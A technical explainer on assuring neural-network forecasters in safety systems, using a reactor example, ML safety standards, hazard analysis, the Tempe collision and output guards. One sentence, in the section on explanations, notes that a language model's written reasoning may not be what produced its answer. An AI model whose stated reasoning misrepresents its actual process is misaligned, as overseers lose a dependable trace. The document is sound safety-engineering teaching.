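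The specification needs separate limits for forecasts that are too high and forecasts that are too low, because one error may be more dangerous than the other. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car misreading a 40 mph speed sign, which is much less dangerous if the car reads 30 mph than if it reads 70 mph. For the reactor, suppose the vessel normally runs at 80 °C, the oracle stops the feed when its forecast passes 120 °C, and nothing can stop the reaction once the vessel reaches 140 °C. The dangerous error is to forecast 120 °C or less when the true peak would be 140 °C or more. A forecast of 125 °C for a true peak of 200 °C is 75 °C too low, but it still stops the feed.

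Ordinary accuracy measures ignore this difference. The mean squared error penalises a forecast 15 °C too low as much as one 15 °C too high, and training a network to minimise it can produce dangerous answers. Suppose certain readings lead to a peak of 90 °C in 80% of cases and 150 °C in the other 20%. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 150 = 102 °C. The feed would continue every time, although one case in five ends in disaster. The engineers could instead train the network to forecast a temperature that the true peak exceeds in at most 5% of cases, by using an error measure that counts each degree of under-prediction 19 times as heavily as a degree of over-prediction. The forecast for the same readings would then be 150 °C.

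The two directions of error also need different units. The dangerous error should be counted per cooling failure, and there is one such failure every five years. If the oracle is a second channel that may miss one failure in ten, and the engineers reserve 2 in 100 for its sensors, logic and valve, the network may miss 8 in 100. Over-prediction should be counted per year of normal running, when the network makes one forecast a minute. An accuracy of 99.9% would allow some 526 false alarms a year. To keep to one unnecessary stop a year, the network may raise a false alarm in only about one forecast in 526,000. The less dangerous error therefore has a far stricter limit per forecast, because it has many more opportunities to occur. The engineers should also check that false alarms are harmless, since every unnecessary stop means a restart, which has its own risks.

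Latency is the time between a query and its answer. Hawkins and colleagues point out that it depends on the hardware, so engineers cannot fully specify or test it on the model alone and have to test the integrated component. The reactor's network might have to answer within 5 seconds, from readings no more than 10 seconds old. With one query a minute, a cooling failure that begins just after a reading could then take 75 seconds to show up in a forecast.

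Finally, the specification has to define when the oracle must return "no answer". The obvious cases are a missing sensor reading, a late result and inputs outside the operating domain, which the system first has to detect. Another is a forecast below the present temperature, because the highest temperature from now on can't be lower than the temperature now. The specification also has to limit how often the oracle may return "no answer", because otherwise a network that never answered would meet every accuracy requirement. A limit of 0.1% of queries would still allow almost nine hours a year without answers. Stopping the feed each time might mean hundreds of stops, so the engineers might prefer to let production continue and count a missing answer during a cooling failure as a miss.

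| Item | Requirement for the forecaster as a second channel |
|---|---|
| Query | Once a minute: the highest temperature in the next 20 minutes if the feed continues at its present rate |
| Operating domain | One recipe, vessel 40–90% full, cooling water at 5–25 °C, cooling flow from full to none |
| Under-prediction | In at most 8 of 100 cooling failures that would take the vessel to 140 °C, no forecast above 120 °C in time to prevent it |
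| Over-prediction | At most one unnecessary stop a year |
| Latency | Answer within 5 seconds, from readings no more than 10 seconds old |
| No answer | Required for missing readings, inputs outside the domain, late results and impossible forecasts; at most 0.1% of queries; a miss if it lets a cooling failure through |

The engineers can test these requirements before any network exists. Hawkins and colleagues recommend expert review and simulating a system that meets the requirements. For the reactor, a simple program could take the true peak from the simulator, alter it by the largest error the requirements permit, and pass the result on as the forecast. If the simulated vessel ruptures too often, the requirements are too loose.

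An example from Hawkins and colleagues shows how much a single accuracy figure can leave out. A car has to identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away, and one requirement they derive from this is to detect any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. The figure is only illustrative, but it doesn't distinguish missed people from false detections, or a network that misses everyone in a few scattered video frames from one that never detects a particular person.

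ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) gives car makers a method for deriving safety requirements, including how to refine the input space, restrict wrong outputs, and choose metrics and thresholds. ISO adds that AI applications vary too much and change too quickly for it to set detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptable. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that the method also assumes someone has already broken the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle down into error rates for the AI component. It argues that this assumption does not hold for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions and hand control back to a human. For the reactor, the calculation from rupture frequency to missed cooling failures provides this breakdown.

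### Data in place of a specification

The table limits how often the forecaster may be wrong, but the right forecast for any particular state of the reactor comes from the training data. TR 5469 says that the selection of training data and the error measure used in training together replace a formal specification of behaviour. It warns that a model cannot learn what is missing from the data and is likely to learn what is there, though not always perfectly.

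Training data are awkward to use as a specification. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a safety measure to a particular requirement and test it separately. With a network, an engineer who adds examples of pump failures to reduce one risk can't be sure that training will have the intended effect, and the new examples may also change the forecasts for blocked pipes. Adelard also notes that the data may not match what the designers thought they had specified.

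Under TR 5469, engineers therefore check the data against the hazard analysis. They check whether the data include every safety-relevant scenario the analysis found, and whether the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk. They then check whether the examples of each situation are numerous and diverse enough, and whether the answers stay stable across inputs that a human would group together.

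AMLAS, a method Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, derives data requirements from the safety requirements under four headings. *Relevance* means the data match the intended use, for example, that X-ray images come from the types of machine the hospitals have. *Completeness* means the data cover the operating domain, and *accuracy* includes correct labels. *Balance* concerns how the examples are distributed. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate it with a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients. AMLAS also requires three separate data sets: one for developing the model, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification.

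*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives the longer list in ISO/PAS 8800, which has nine properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Under the specification, a data set has its own life cycle of requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance, and engineers analyse the first three stages for shortcomings that could affect safety. Some of the resulting requirements are easy to check but weak on their own. One example in the paper is that a test set shall contain at least 2,200 real-world frames. A car could record that many in a few minutes on one street, so the requirement helps only alongside others that specify what the frames show.

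Independence is easy to violate by accident. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of developers who put successive frames of one video into both the training and test sets, so the test partly measures memorization. The reactor's records have the same problem, because one minute of a batch closely resembles the next. The engineers should assign each batch as a whole to one set or the other.

Completeness is harder to achieve. Ten years of operation produce about 5.3 million one-minute records but only about two cooling failures. If these fill 40 minutes, a network that got all 40 wrong and the rest right would still be correct more than 99.999% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the network misses at most 8 failures in 100, it must catch every failure in a test containing at least 36 independent, representative ones. Almost all of these must come from a simulator or deliberate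 experiments, so the simulator's assumptions about how cooling fails become part of the specification. Balance and representativeness also conflict here, because the training set needs many more failures than the plant experiences, while the test set needs a realistic mixture of failure types.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Even a good data set may not determine how the network behaves. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out test data from the same source as the training data. Developers then unknowingly choose between these models, for instance through the random seed that sets a network's initial weights. Ladkin cites this work as highly relevant to accuracy and traceability.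 He suspects that a related fault, in which a network's answers depend on the order of its training data, is a special case of underspecification.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. On the usual test images the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the usual images was a weak predictor of its score on the pixelated ones. A larger classifier trained on much more data averaged 86.2% on the usual images and 55.5% on the pixelated ones, but its standard deviation also grew, from 0.09 to 0.8 points.

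The drop in the average shows that pixelation is difficult. The wider spread reveals underspecification, because every copy was trained on the same data and given the same test.

Another of their examples is more like the reactor. Early in an epidemic, case numbers show how fast infections grow. This growth rate is the difference between the rate at which people infect others and the rate at which they recover, and many pairs of rates give the same difference. D'Amour and colleagues fitted a simple epidemic model to such data and got forecasts that matched the early cases equally well but differed by orders of magnitude at the peak.

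When the reactor's temperature is steady, the cooling removes as much heat as the reaction gives off, but the temperature doesn't show how much heat that is. Suppose that one network's forecasts correspond to 60 kilowatts each of heating and cooling, another's correspond to 180 kilowatts of each, and every 60 kilowatts of surplus heat warms the vessel by 1 °C a minute. Both networks correctly forecast 80 °C in normal operation. If the cooling stops and, for simplicity, the heat output stays constant, the first forecasts 100 °C after 20 minutes and the second 140 °C. Only the second forecast would trigger a stop to the feed. Measuring the cooling water's flow rate and temperature rise would show how much heat it removes, and so which network is right. Epidemiologists likewise use outside data on how long patients remain infectious.

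Newer work finds the same effect in individual answers. For *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 medical-imaging networks in groups of 50. Within each group, the networks differed only in the random initial weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, statistical tests could not distinguish any network from the best one in its group, with two exceptions. But the share of images on which a group's networks did not all give the same answer ranged from 1.2% for one blood-cell group to 50% for one breast-ultrasound group.

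The 50% figure should be read with care because it includes cases where only one of the 50 networks disagreed. The networks also counted as "indistinguishable" partly because the test sets were small, and some differed by up to 16% in measured accuracy without failing the statistical test. This offers safety engineers little reassurance, because rare failures provide only small test sets. Lockfisch and colleagues also found that larger networks disagreed less where they were more accurate, so better models reduce the problem.

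They recommend querying several networks and referring a case to a human expert when too few agree. An engineer could use the same rule to define "no answer" for the reactor. The rule would not catch errors that all the networks share, which Lockfisch and colleagues also observed.

*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows by simulation that variation between random seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms another. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), on financial time series, explains that many different models fit weakly informative data almost equally well. It raises the question of whether some of these models are just as accurate and also satisfy known constraints, such as an output that only moves in one direction as an input increases.

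Such constraints are useful additional requirements. If everything else stays the same, less cooling must never lower the forecast peak, and engineers can check this by changing one input at a time. D'Amour and colleagues call this a contrastive test. They also describe stratified tests, which compare accuracy across subgroups, and shifted tests, which change the data in a specific way. At the reactor, a stratified test could compare pump failures with blocked pipes, and a shifted test could compare winter cooling water with summer water. The engineers also have to link their evidence to one particular trained network. If they retrain it and change only the random seed, an equal score on the old test is not enough to show that the evidence still applies.

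### Explanations as evidence

If engineers could see why the forecaster gave an answer, they might rely less on testing. TR 5469 states that if people could fully explain a network's behaviour, they could in principle assure it under existing standards like other software. Current methods fall well short of a full explanation. A typical one produces a heat map of the inputs, or the parts of the network, that contributed most to an answer.

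Heat maps are useful for finding faults. Adelard describes how a network meant to detect anomalies in X-ray images might instead learn to recognise the name of the hospital that sent most of the positive examples. A heat map could expose this by highlighting the name. At the reactor, a heat map might show that the forecast depends strongly on the time of day and hardly at all on the cooling flow, which would be a good reason to reject the network. Explanations can also help investigators after an accident, if the system recorded the inputs.

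A heat map that highlights the cooling flow doesn't show that the network uses that input correctly, or that it will do so during the next failure. TR 5469 warns that an explanation can be clear and coherent but inaccurate or incomplete. It also warns that understanding a network's middle layers is not enough to justify safe behaviour, because unexplained processing in other layers can invalidate that justification. Heat maps therefore do not make a network traceable in Ladkin's sense, which requires a chain of reasoning that justifies the answer. A language model's visible reasoning is not a dependable trace either, because the steps it writes out may not be the ones that produced its answer.

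Engineers can get closer to traceability by changing what they ask the network for. The network could estimate how much heat the reaction is giving off, and a conventional program could subtract the measured cooling and calculate the peak. The estimate would then be a step in the calculation rather than a description added afterwards, and engineers could compare it with measurements during normal production. They would still be unable to see how the network reached its estimate, but they could review every later step in the usual way.

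## Tracing how a wrong answer can cause harm

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways in which equipment can cause harm. It covers both why a component might fail and how that failure would affect everything connected to it. The established methods remain useful for tracing the effects of an oracle's wrong answers. For example, engineers can work out what a wrong forecast from the reactor's network would do, even if they cannot see how the network reached it. The methods are much less useful for finding the causes, because a trained network lacks the structure that analysts normally examine.

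### Three methods and the information they require

*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes how analysts start from a design description, list the ways each part can fail, and determine the causes and effects. They then rate each failure's severity, likelihood and chance of detection to calculate a risk priority number. The reactor's cooling pump, for example, might seize, leak or run slowly, and engineers know from long experience what causes each failure.

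A *fault tree* works downwards from the hazardous event. The reactor vessel ruptures if the cooling, the trip and the relief valve all fail. The trip fails if its sensor, its logic or its valve fails. Analysts continue down to basic events for which they have data.

Both methods treat an accident as a chain of events. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed, treats it as a failure of control. Analysts draw a diagram of the controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. They then look for *unsafe control actions*. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four cases, which apply to the command "stop the feed" as follows:

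- Nobody gives the command during a cooling failure.
- The command itself causes a hazard, for instance through an unnecessary restart.
- The command comes too late.
- The command ends too soon, and the feed resumes before the vessel has cooled.

Finally, the analysts look for reasons each case might occur. A common one is that the controller has a wrong picture of the process, and an oracle's answers are part of that picture. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies the four cases to feedback as well as commands in its analysis of a neural-network autopilot. Analysts can treat an oracle's answers in the same way.

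| Method | What analysts need | What a trained network does not supply |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Parts with separate functions and known ways of failing | Separate functions for its weights, so analysts have to treat the whole network as one part |
| Fault tree | Basic events, their probabilities, and which of them are independent | A list of causes below "the forecast is wrong", or grounds for assuming independence |
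| STPA | Commands, feedback and the logic that connects them | Readable logic |

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) explains the last row by noting that a learned controller's logic is spread across the network, and that analysing every combination of situation and action at once quickly becomes intractable.

By contrast, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argues that machine learning has distinctive faults, such as a poor training set, but no distinctive failures. Like ordinary software, it fails by giving an incorrect output for some input, so existing failure analysis applies. This is right about the effects, since the feed valve responds to a forecast of 100 °C in the same way whether a network or a programming mistake produced it. But besides listing "incorrect output" in an FMEA, engineers need to know which outputs will be wrong and when. They can find this out by reading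 the code of ordinary software, but not that of a neural network.

### Systematic failures that look random

Clause 9.2 of TR 5469 gives five reasons why trained networks are hard to verify, and each also affects hazard analysis. Without a prior specification, analysts have no full definition of a wrong answer. They cannot separate one behaviour from another, so fixing one failure mode may change the others. Test coverage is limited because a network's structure, unlike an ordinary program's, does not correspond to the structure of the problem. Outputs seem unpredictable, although the algorithm is deterministic. Finally, conditions can drift from the training data after the analysis is complete.

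A network's wrong answers are systematic failures, but they seem to occur at random as the plant passes through different states. This is because exactly the same readings almost never recur, and nobody knows which combinations produce errors. Adelard concludes that such failures are systematic in principle but more practical to treat as random.

Engineers who do so should not assume that the errors are independent. Suppose one forecast in ten is too low during cooling failures. If the errors were independent, ten successive forecasts would all be too low in only one cooling failure in ten billion. In practice, readings change little from one minute to the next, so if the first forecast is too low, the next nine probably are too. *Fibres of Failure* (2018) identified groups of inputs for which an industrial model's predictions were consistently close to 100 °C too high or too low. At the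 reactor, forecasts 100 °C too low would leave the feed running for any true peak up to 220 °C.

Errors may also be more common during the events that matter most. Adelard points out that unexpected behaviour is more likely on inputs that the training data represent poorly, such as those that occur after another component fails. A cooling failure therefore both creates the demand and makes a wrong forecast more likely. A fault tree that treated the cooling failure and the wrong forecast as independent events, using the network's error rate in normal production, would underestimate the risk.

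### Failure modes of answers

Because the causes are hard to find, an FMEA of an oracle can start from its answers. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) separates the failure modes of a software module from those of its outputs, noting that a network's code can run successfully on an unfamiliar image and still produce an incorrect detection. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), on highly automated driving, lists false detections, missed objects, wrong positions, slow computation and unreliable confidence estimates. The table below adapts these ideas to answers in general and adds errors in how the user reads them.

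| Failure mode | Example at the reactor | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong but plausible | A forecast of 95 °C when the true peak will be 150 °C | Later measurements, possibly too late |
| Wrong and confident | The same forecast with a stated margin of 2 °C | A comparison of stated margins with past errors |
| Late | A forecast after 40 seconds instead of 5 | A timer |
| Missing | No forecast, because a sensor reading is absent | A check for a new value |
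| Unstable | Forecasts of 118, 131 and 109 °C while the readings hardly change | A comparison of successive answers |
| Right but misread | An operator raises the feed, relying on a forecast that assumed the present rate | A review of how people and programs use the answer |

Another part of the system can block a right answer. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives the example of a validation step that suppresses correct outputs. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* suggests adding a generic "unknown failure mode" to any list of failure modes. Engineers can still trace what would happen if the network returned the most harmful value possible, even though the entry does not help them find a cause.

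*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends FMEA by connecting each failure mode to its typical causes, observable signals and controls. The causes include organisational ones, such as weak change control. TR 5469 also suggests applying FMEA to the training process, whose steps engineers can inspect even when they cannot interpret the resulting network. For the reactor, one step is to simulate cooling failures to produce training data. If the simulator covers failed pumps but not blocked pipes, the network may underestimate the danger of a blockage.

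### Two wrong answers at the reactor

Suppose this network is in use when a blockage stops the cooling completely. The vessel is at 80 °C and warms by 3 °C a minute. After the feed stops, the liquid already in the vessel will heat it by a further 30 °C. To keep the vessel below 140 °C, the feed has to stop before the vessel reaches 110 °C, ten minutes after the cooling fails. The conventional trip acts at 100 °C, just under seven minutes after the cooling fails.

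Each minute, the network wrongly forecasts a peak only 8 °C above the present temperature. The forecasts rise smoothly and never fall below the measured temperature, so a check for impossible values does not reject them. They first exceed 120 °C after eleven minutes, when the vessel is at 113 °C. The oracle then stops the feed, but the vessel still heats up to 143 °C and the reaction runs away.

If the oracle is a second channel, the conventional trip should have stopped the feed four minutes earlier, and a rupture requires both the trip and the relief valve to fail. If the forecast has replaced the measured temperature inside the trip, only the relief valve remains to prevent a rupture.

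The FMEA's search for observable signals could help catch the wrong forecast. When the cooling fails, the network forecasts that the vessel will stay at or below 88 °C for the next 20 minutes, but the vessel exceeds that temperature in less than three. A program that compared earlier forecasts with new measurements could detect the error with about seven minutes left to stop the feed.

A late forecast is dangerous at this reactor mainly if the program keeps using the last one it received. Under the specification, a cooling failure can take up to 75 seconds to show up in a forecast, but the vessel warms by less than 4 °C in that time, and even another five minutes' delay would leave time to stop the feed. But if the network's computer stalls just before the cooling fails, the program may keep reading 82 °C and leave the feed on however hot the vessel becomes. This fault is in ordinary software,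 so analysts can find it by checking what the program does when no new value arrives.

In a car, a much shorter delay can be critical. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) puts late perception in the least controllable class, because the driver cannot take over in time.

### Unstable answers in the Tempe collision

Before the 2018 collision in Tempe, Uber's test car repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

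| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
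| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | A warning sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects in its class. It discarded the earlier positions whenever the classification changed, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted long enough, the system predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

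Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and the operator could take over. But the operator was looking down until about a second before impact and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before it. By the end of the delay, the system could no longer prevent the collision by braking within its limits. Uber had designed it to respond to that situation with a warning and a gradual slowdown, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact, and the car struck the pedestrian at 39 mph.

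The car needed about 42 metres to stop, calculated from the system's braking limits. It could have stopped in time if it had started braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, more than three seconds after it first detected her.

The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so an analysis of broken parts alone would have missed this accident. The system misclassified the pedestrian, and each time the classification changed, another part of the software made the error worse by discarding the record of the pedestrian's movement. A wrong label that stayed the same would have preserved that record, although the assumption about lanes might still have produced a wrong predicted path.

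Analysts who started an STPA from the command "brake" and the case "too late" could have found the lost tracking history and the one-second delay. Both resulted from design rules that they could have examined without understanding the network. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep the history and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision.

Volvo also simulated how its own automatic braking, which Uber's system had disabled, would have responded. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. However, the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

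### Pathologies that show no symptom

The recorded data from Tempe clearly showed the changing classifications afterwards, but some defects leave no such record. Adelard describes AI failures in medical terms. A *pathology* is an unwanted behaviour, such as a hallucination or a systematic bias, that can result in an error and then a system failure. Its *cause* is a problem in the algorithm, data or software that developers failed to prevent or detect. A *symptom* is an observable sign in the output or user interface. Adelard uses this scheme partly because it is hard to say what counts as a fault in a network whose behaviour comes from data rather than an engineered design.

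At the reactor, a network trained only on data from steady production might underestimate the reaction's heat, and this pathology would have no symptom until the cooling failed. Adelard warns that some pathologies have no observable or distinguishable symptom, for example when an output is wrong but highly plausible. A safety argument that relies on operators noticing errors does not cover these cases.

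*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* adds a trigger to a similar chain. A weakness in the network produces an error only when particular input data triggers it, and the error causes a system failure only in some situations. Engineers can therefore improve the network, keep triggering inputs away from it, or limit the effect of its errors.

Adelard recommends looking for pathologies by examining several models of the same system, including models of its architecture, control relationships and users' tasks. Analysts then apply guidewords to each model, such as "more", "less" and "other" for data flows. No broad set of guidewords for AI pathologies exists yet, and Adelard lists developing one as a subject for research.

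### What STPA has found in learned components

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 studies that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. Of these, 29 modelled only the system in operation, and the other two also covered development. None of the 31 examined the inner workings of the learned component.

Qi and colleagues therefore proposed DeepSTPA, which adds the network's layers and the stages of its development to the control diagram. They applied it to an emergency braking system that learned by trial and error. Ordinary STPA could show that the network might fail to give the correct braking signal. DeepSTPA also revealed possible causes, such as a reward that omitted some of the system's goals, or a layer that extracted too little information from its input.

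In their own qualitative comparison, Qi and colleagues rated DeepSTPA as more comprehensive but also slower and more difficult. The comparison does not establish that any of the suggested causes was present in the network, so it supports using DeepSTPA to generate questions for developers, but not to diagnose a particular network.

Senczyszyn and colleagues ran experiments to look for the causes of unsafe actions in a simulated delivery drone with a learned controller. They divided the flight into phases, identified unsafe actions during obstacle avoidance, and then varied the wind. The drone avoided a single tree in every test in still air, in 95% of tests at a wind speed of 4.5 metres per second, in 55% at 9 and in 40% at 18. With three trees and no wind, it succeeded in 90% of tests. They attributed the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres that were too large or too small.

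The results do not support Senczyszyn and colleagues' conclusion that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, including winds up to 4.5 metres per second. A 5% failure rate is high, and the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres even in still air. Even 20 successes in 20 flights are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. The study is more convincing as a way of finding weaknesses, though Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee finding every dangerous scenario.

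In both examples the network chooses the action. STPA is easier for an oracle, because analysts can examine most of the control structure in the usual way and use tests to find out when the oracle's answers are wrong. An independent guard can provide some of the same advantage for a network that issues commands. Hobbs and colleagues analysed this arrangement for a proposed flight test. The guard changes any command that would violate a safety boundary, and a human pilot can take control.

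## Limiting what the answer can do

Engineers can limit the harm from a wrong answer without knowing why the network gave it. An *output guard* is a check that blocks or limits the effect of any answer that would leave a region known to be safe. A guard only has to separate safe answers from unsafe ones, which doesn't require working out the right answer. It can often be a small conventional program that engineers develop under IEC 61508 in the usual way.

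### Fixed limits and limits that depend on the plant

The simplest guard is a fixed limit, such as a cap in conventional software or a valve that physically can't open beyond a certain flow. If every value within the limits is safe, the system can keep running whatever the oracle answers, without checking whether the answer is right. Adelard expects this to work mainly for simple outputs, because engineers have to show that every possible combination of values is safe. They also have to show that the AI is better than a conventional alternative, because even a random number generator behind the same limits would cause no immediate hazard.

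A fixed limit on the feed rate is not enough to keep the reactor safe. Suppose each batch needs a set amount of the second liquid, the *charge*, and a mechanical stop on the valve limits the feed to 2% of the charge a minute. If feeding at this rate warms the uncooled vessel by 3 °C a minute, as in the blockage example, the feed has to stop within ten minutes. Halving the limit would allow twenty minutes, but no feed is safe indefinitely without cooling.

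A better limit takes account of the liquid already in the vessel. The guard calculates how hot the vessel would get if the cooling failed now and the feed stopped at once:

temperature reached = present temperature + unreacted fraction × adiabatic rise

The unreacted fraction is the share of the charge that is in the vessel but has not reacted. The adiabatic rise is how much the vessel would warm if the whole charge reacted and no heat escaped. At 80 °C, with an adiabatic rise of 150 K and a limit of 140 °C, the largest safe fraction is (140 − 80) / 150 = 0.4. The guard rejects any feed rate that would take the fraction above 0.4, whatever the oracle advises. Suppose the fraction is 0.37 and the oracle recommends feeding in 5% of the charge over the next minute. On the cautious assumption that none of the liquid reacts in that minute, the fraction would reach 0.42, so the guard would reject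 5% but accept 3%, which would bring the fraction to 0.4.

This guard detects a danger that temperature readings alone would not reveal. If the vessel cools to 60 °C, the reaction slows and unreacted liquid builds up. With an unreacted fraction of 0.7, the vessel looks safer than usual but could reach 60 + 0.7 × 150 = 165 °C.

The limit of 0.4 is valid only if the feed stops as soon as the cooling fails, which the guard could ensure by also reading the cooling flow. If the feed continues until the conventional trip acts at 100 °C, with the fraction still at 0.4, the vessel will reach 160 °C even though the trip worked as designed. To rely on the trip alone, the engineers would have to keep the fraction below (140 − 100) / 150, or about 0.27.

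No sensor measures the unreacted fraction directly, so the guard has to calculate it from the liquid fed in and the heat released so far. When 60% of the charge has reacted, a heat measurement that is 5% too high makes the calculated unreacted fraction 0.03 too low. The vessel could then get 4.5 °C hotter than the guard predicts, so the engineers need a margin for such errors.

A guard can also test an answer on a model before anyone acts on it. Adelard gives the example of testing a planned sequence of actions on a digital twin, a simulation that is updated to match the real plant. If the reactor's oracle proposed a feed schedule for a 50-minute batch, a conventional simulator could run it 50 times, with the cooling failing at a different minute each time. The guard would reject the schedule if the temperature exceeded 140 °C in any run. This check covers the whole plan, but it relies on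 the simulator being accurate and the plant following the simulated course.

### Control barrier functions

The Bureau of Indian Standards' text of TR 5469 uses the term *safety cage* for an arrangement that keeps an AI system within a predefined safe range. It warns that limits based only on the current input are usually unsuitable for equipment that responds slowly. For example, a car travelling towards a wall may still be in a safe position when it is already too late to brake. For such equipment, it suggests control theory methods such as barrier functions.

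A *control barrier function* is a formula, h(x), that measures how much safety margin remains in the state x. The safe set consists of all states for which h(x) ≥ 0, and the boundary is where h(x) = 0. For the reactor, x contains the temperature T and the unreacted fraction u, and the margin is:

h(x) = 140 − T − 150u

At 80 °C with a fraction of 0.2, the margin is 30 °C. The guard accepts only feed rates that satisfy this condition:

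dh/dt ≥ −γh(x)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and γ is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all at the boundary. If the reactor starts in the safe set and the condition always holds, the margin after time t is at least its starting value multiplied by e^(−γt). This bound is never negative, so the reactor never leaves the safe set.

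To apply the condition, the engineers need to know how the feed changes the margin h. When liquid reacts, u falls and T rises correspondingly, so the reaction leaves T + 150u unchanged. Only the feed increases this sum, and only the cooling reduces it. If the feed adds a fraction f of the charge per minute and the cooling alone would lower the temperature by c °C per minute, then dh/dt = c − 150f. The highest permitted feed rate is therefore (c + γh) / 150. This simple model ignores, among other things, the temperature of the incoming liquid.

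The table shows the result at 80 °C with γ = 0.1 per minute.

| Unreacted fraction | Margin h | Cooling c | Highest feed rate, share of charge per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 °C | 3 °C a minute | 4% |
| 0.3 | 15 °C | 3 °C a minute | 3% |
| 0.4 | 0 °C | 3 °C a minute | 2% |
| 0.4 | 0 °C | None | 0% |
| 0.2 | 30 °C | None | 2% |

If the oracle recommends a lower rate than the table allows, the guard leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it reduces the rate to the permitted maximum. A permitted rate always exists here, because stopping the feed satisfies the condition in every safe state. Engineers have to check that a safe action is always available in each application, because a barrier function can't guarantee safety if the equipment can reach a state where no available action keeps it safe.

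With no cooling, as in the last row, the guard still allows some feed and gradually uses up the remaining margin. The vessel would stay within 140 °C in theory, but good operating practice calls for an additional rule that stops the feed when the cooling fails. The 140 °C guarantee also assumes that the valve responds immediately. If the valve stays open at 2% for another minute, the temperature the vessel can reach rises by 3 °C.

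TR 5469 adds that the safe sets are usually conservative and that the method does not actively return the system to safer states. Engineers can therefore also use a barrier function to decide when to switch to a conventional backup controller.

### How tight the guard should be

Adelard uses three regions to describe where a guard or monitor has to act:

- **Operational envelope.** The conditions in which engineers normally expect the system to work, as defined by the application and its requirements.
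- **Safe region.** The conditions in which the system remains safe, as derived from the safety requirements and hazard analysis.
- **Effective region.** The conditions in which the supplier's specifications and tests show that the AI works well.

The operational envelope should lie inside both the safe region and the effective region. For the reactor, the safe region contains the states with h(x) ≥ 0, and the effective region depends on the forecaster's tests. If the engineers tested the forecaster on pump failures but not on blocked pipes, a blockage would be inside the envelope but outside the effective region. The forecasts might then be poor, although the vessel would still be safe at first. Conversely, the network might forecast well in a state that is already unsafe, such as a fraction of 0.45 at 80 °C.

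An output guard protects the boundary of the safe region. The boundary of the effective region is harder to find and requires other monitors, which check the inputs or the network's confidence. Adelard warns that the effective region has no simple shape and may contain isolated inputs on which the AI fails. The guard therefore has to work throughout the envelope, including where the tests went well.

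A tighter guard is easier to justify but limits how useful the AI can be. Suppose the reaction rate is proportional to the unreacted fraction, so that a fraction of 0.2 uses up 2% of the charge a minute. At the limit of 0.4, the vessel can steadily use 4% a minute if the cooling is sufficient, and feeding in the charge takes about 25 minutes. At the stricter limit of 0.27, it takes about 37 minutes. The simpler protection would therefore add about 12 minutes to each batch.

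If the guard is very tight, the oracle may contribute almost nothing. TR 5469 notes that simple output limits can make an AI component mimic the limiter, which removes the reason for having the AI component. At the reactor, the oracle might always recommend more feed than the guard allows. The valve would then stay at the guard's limit, and a program that followed the limit would perform equally well. Engineers can look for this by recording how often the guard changes the advice and comparing production with and without the oracle.

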